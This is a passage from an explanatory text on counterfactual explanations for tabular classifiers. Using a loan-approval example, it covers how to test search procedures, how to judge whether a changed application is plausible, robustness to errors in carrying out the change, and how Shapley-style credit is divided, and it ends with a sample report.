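A subset table covers only the set that the search found. On a small problem, the analyst can check for sets that the search missed by comparing the result with a complete search. In the loan example, 18 of the 32 versions of the application are still unqueried after the greedy run and pruning. Querying them confirms that all eight approved versions contain both A and B.

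With thirty features, she can pick twelve, hold the other eighteen at their original values, and query all 4,096 combinations. She then runs her usual search on the same twelve. If it misses a smaller counterfactual that the exhaustive query found, she has little reason to trust it on all thirty. She can repeat the comparison for several applicants to get a success rate, though a high rate may only mean that these applicants were easy to explain.

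A planted interaction makes the test harder. The analyst writes her own classifier with the same number of features as the real one, and plants in it an AND rule of a chosen length and a decoy like C. Completing only part of the rule produces no gain. (In the classifiers planted to test GeCo, partial progress probably did produce a gain.) Since she knows the answer, she can count how often the search finds it within her query budget.

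For the simplest search, she can calculate the result. Suppose she queries 40 random versions and changes each yes/no feature with probability ½. The chance that at least one version contains a whole rule of length r is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ʳ)⁴⁰:

| Changes the rule requires | Chance that a version contains them all |
|---|---|
| 2 | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 99.5% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 4% |

If none of 40 such versions of a real application changes the output, a rule that requires two or three changes is unlikely, unless other changes hide its effect. A rule that requires ten could easily exist. Beam and genetic searches have no simple formula for the chance of missing a rule, so she needs the planted classifier to estimate it.

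She should also test her procedure on a classifier built without any interaction, in which small separate gains add up to cross the threshold. If the procedure reports that those changes work only together, she has checked only whether the decision changed and ignored how much each change raised the output.

### Whether the changed application is plausible

Each value in a joint change can be common even if the combination never occurs. Suppose one applicant in ten is under 21, and one in ten has spent more than twenty years with the same employer. If the two were independent, one applicant in a hundred would meet both conditions, but in reality nobody does. Taking the candidate values from real data doesn't prevent such a combination, because the analyst chooses the values for each feature separately.

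A joint search makes the problem worse because it tries many combinations and keeps whichever moves the output furthest. Hase and colleagues found that unnatural texts make extreme outputs easier to reach, so the search may expose behaviour that the model has but no real application would trigger.

If the analyst has past applications, she can count how many contain the proposed combination. She can also compare the distance from the changed application to its nearest real neighbour with the usual distance between neighbours. Queries alone cannot provide this information, so without data she has to ask someone who knows the business.

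How much plausibility matters depends on who will use the result. An applicant has to follow the advice, so an impossible combination is useless to her. An auditor wants to know how the model responds to anything the system accepts, including typing errors and false statements. If the form lets a 20-year-old claim 25 years of employment and the model approves the loan, the auditor has found a fault worth reporting. She needs to consider plausibility only when estimating how many real applicants the fault affects.

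Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that the same choice of replacement values can help one reader and mislead another. They trained a logistic regression on loans from Lending Club, a peer lending platform, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted probability of default above 23%. One refused applicant had asked for $28,000, $16,122 more than the average loan. Replacing this amount with the average was enough to reverse the refusal.

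They then replaced each value with the one a linear regression predicted for successful applicants with the same other features. By this standard, the loan was only $123 too large, while the applicant's income was $32,568 too low, and low income became the only explanation. They suggest that a comparison with the average may satisfy a manager, but an applicant who wants advice needs a comparison with similar people who succeeded. However, each regression predicts one feature from the original values of the others, so changing several features at once can still produce a combination that no successful applicant has.

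### How methods from 2026 enforce plausibility

Three methods from 2026 use data to learn where plausible counterfactuals lie. In exchange, each makes more changes, makes larger changes or succeeds less often.

*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that normally compresses an input and reconstructs it, to return a counterfactual instead. Training penalizes the network for changing many features, breaking causal rules, and leaving densely populated regions. The last penalty uses the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a much higher value indicates an outlier.

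On nine features of the Adult data, every FCx counterfactual reversed the prediction, but the average one changed about 4.6 features. DiCE changed 3.5 and reversed the prediction for 94% of people, while a method called CEM changed only 2.1 and reversed it for 74%. FCx was better at following rules. One version was required not to make anyone younger and met this requirement in 75% of cases, compared with 12% for DiCE.

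So a quarter of its counterfactuals still made the person younger, because the rule is only a penalty in the training objective. An analyst who chooses candidate values herself can avoid breaking the rule by leaving out all lower ages. The evidence on density is weaker still. Markou and colleagues counted at least 30 outliers among the FCx counterfactuals and none among those from DiCE. They also calculated the outlier factor by comparing the counterfactuals with each other, so a good score doesn't show that a counterfactual resembles real people.

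*FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) matches each instance with the ten most similar real instances that received the desired decision, and trains a network to move it towards them. A second network, the gate, then selects which features keep their original values. Across six datasets, FlowCF changed 29% of the numerical features, while DiCE, the best of six rival methods, changed 89%. FlowCF reversed the decision for 93.9% of instances on average, but for only 84.1% on a credit-default dataset, where DiCE always succeeded.

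Including categorical features changes the comparison. On the Adult data, which has four numerical and eight categorical features in this study, the published shares imply that FlowCF changed about 4.9 features and DiCE about 3.2. On the other three datasets with both kinds of feature, FlowCF changed fewer features in total than DiCE.

The counterfactual's plausibility is also uncertain. After gating, it mixes the original person's values with values that point towards someone else's, and the mixture may resemble neither person. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi report no separate measure of this. FlowCF doesn't query the classifier when it produces an explanation, so the analyst should query it once for each counterfactual to catch those that don't change the output.

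The third method, DensityFlow, is designed to find counterfactuals that still work after the lender replaces its model. Classifiers trained on the same data tend to disagree where data are sparse, so an implausible counterfactual in such a region may fail under the new model. In *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a network to distinguish real data from random noise. They use its scores, which approximate the density of the data, to steer each change towards dense regions.

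Tan and colleagues tested the counterfactuals on seven classifiers. On the Adult data, an average of 90.1% reached the desired class, compared with 81.5% without the density guidance. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, the guidance raised the average only from 71.8% to 75.7%, a small gain relative to the variation between runs. Stricter density requirements also forced larger changes. The researchers measured the size of the changes but not how many features changed, so the effect on sparsity is unknown.

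They also warn that some legitimate cases are rare and that historical data may contain few members of some groups. With any method of this kind, an analyst who discards every unusual combination may therefore withhold workable advice from the applicants who most need it.

### Small errors in carrying out the change

Even plausible advice can fail if an applicant saves slightly less than she planned, or if something else in her file changes while she is saving. Virgolin and Fracaros (2023) treat these two cases separately in *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations*.

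They prove that the closest counterfactual fails if the applicant falls at all short of the changes it requires, because a smaller change that still succeeded would itself be a closer counterfactual. For example, if £45,000 is the lowest income that secures approval, £44,900 is not enough. The same danger arises when the analyst reduces a numerical change to the smallest amount that works.

If the applicant falls short, she can still go further in the same direction, but she may be unable to reverse a shift in a feature that she was supposed to leave alone. Virgolin and Fracaros give the example of inflation, which can rise so far that a bank stops offering a certain kind of loan.

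Virgolin and Fracaros simulated such errors on five datasets with random forests and neural networks. When the search had ignored the errors, the original change and the later corrections together generally required 5 to 10 times the planned effort, and in the worst cases more than 100 times. A search that allowed for errors found counterfactuals that required 1 to 7 times the effort of the ordinary ones. Some of these also changed more features, up to about three more in one dataset, or 30% of its features. The multiples are only a rough guide because Virgolin and Fracaros chose the size of the possible errors by hand.

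The analyst can allow for a shortfall without extra queries by adding the largest likely shortfall to the size of each proposed change. To allow for shifts in the unchanged features, she has to query a sample of slightly altered versions of each candidate. Virgolin and Fracaros used 64 per candidate.

In the loan example, the loan is still approved after any change in the other three features, but not if either document is missing. The applicant should therefore be told that the lender must accept both documents and that she has some freedom over the size of the loan.

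### Dividing the credit

People often want to know which change mattered most. The subset table gives no reason to favour either A or B, but two common methods still give each a score.

A greedy ordering assigns each change the rise in the classifier's output at the step where that change is added. A and B tie at the first step, so the order of the columns can decide which gets 0 and which gets the full 0.50.

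Shapley values average each change's contribution over all orders. A adds nothing when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, so its average is 0.25, as is B's. Meulemeester and colleagues call this "CounterShapley" when only the changes in a counterfactual receive values. SHAP uses an average prediction as its baseline, but CounterShapley uses the instance's own output, so the values here add up to 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. For k changes, the calculation needs the outputs of all 2ᵏ subsets, which takes no further queries if the analyst has already made the subset table. For larger sets, a greedy ordering needs fewer queries and gives the same values if the output is additive.

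Meulemeester and colleagues compare the greedy ordering with CounterShapley values in an example with four changes to a loan application. In the greedy ordering, a higher salary raises the classifier's score the most, but only because it comes after the changes of sex and place. Its share of the CounterShapley total is 23.2%. Changing sex has little effect alone, but it has the largest share, 40.6%, because it makes the other changes more effective.

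A change can even have a negative value and still be necessary. They found such a case in a random forest that predicts the quality of wine. One change lowered the score when made alone and had a negative CounterShapley value, but without it the predicted class stayed the same. A small example with two changes, P and Q, shows how this can happen at a threshold of 0.50:

| | Without Q | With Q |
|---|---|---|
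| Without P | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| With P | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Q lowers the output by 0.25 when it comes first and raises it by 0.07 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.09. P's Shapley value is 0.31. An applicant who leaves out Q because its value is negative gets an output of 0.45, and the lender refuses her.

### Whether importance weights explain a decision

Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that importance weights cannot explain decisions, even when the weights describe the decision instead of the output. They constructed three small classifiers for an instance whose three yes/no features all equal 1. The decision is positive if the score is at least 1, and changing a feature means setting it to 0. The Shapley weights for the decision are identical in all three:

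| Score | Weights | What reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | x₁ and x₂ together |
| x₁x₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | x₁ alone or x₂ alone |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + 3x₁x₂x₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Any one of the three |

In the third classifier, changing x₃ alone reverses the decision, but x₃ has a weight of zero because its positive and negative effects in different orders cancel out.

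The ambiguity also arose with the Lending Club loans. For one refused applicant, the researchers allowed only the loan amount and the income to change. Either change alone was enough for approval, and each had a weight of 0.5. When they lowered the lender's maximum acceptable probability of default by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the weights stayed at 0.5 each.

A defender of importance weights can reply that they have a different purpose, which is to measure how much each feature contributes on average. Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept this, writing that such methods "were not designed to explain system decisions", and Meulemeester and colleagues recommend SHAP for seeing how every feature influences the score.

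The reply is sound, but an average still doesn't help a refused applicant. You can calculate the two weights of 0.25 from the four outputs in the subset table, but not the outputs from the weights. The analyst should therefore report the table, and add weights only for readers who want a ranking.

### A completed report for the loan example

The report below uses the greedy run from the start of this section, which took 12 queries after the one for the instance. Pruning needed only one more, for A and B without C, because the search had already tried the other subsets. The analyst then used two queries to test adding a larger loan (D) or a new phone number (E) to A and B.

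| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Instance | Application as submitted, output 0.30, refused at a threshold of 0.50 |
| Candidate values | One per feature: the applicant makes the change or does not |
| Changes that reverse the decision | Proof of income (A) and a guarantor (B), output 0.80 |
| Subset outputs | None 0.30, A 0.30, B 0.30, A and B 0.80 |
| Interaction | 0.50, the whole of the rise |
| Search used | Greedy, ties accepted in alphabetical order, stopped on crossing the threshold; pruning then removed C |
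| Queries spent | 16 of a possible 32 |
| Ties met | A, B and E at 0.40 in the second round |
| Smaller sets | None: all five single changes end in refusal |
| Other sets of two | Unknown: the search left five of the ten pairs untested |
| Effect of errors | Refusal at 0.30 if either document is missing; approval at 0.70 to 0.90 if one other feature changes |
| Plausibility | Unknown: the analyst had no past applications for comparison |
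| Credit, if required | 0.25 each, with no effect from either alone |
| Wording for the applicant | "You would get this loan with both proof of income and a guarantor. Either one alone would not change the decision." |
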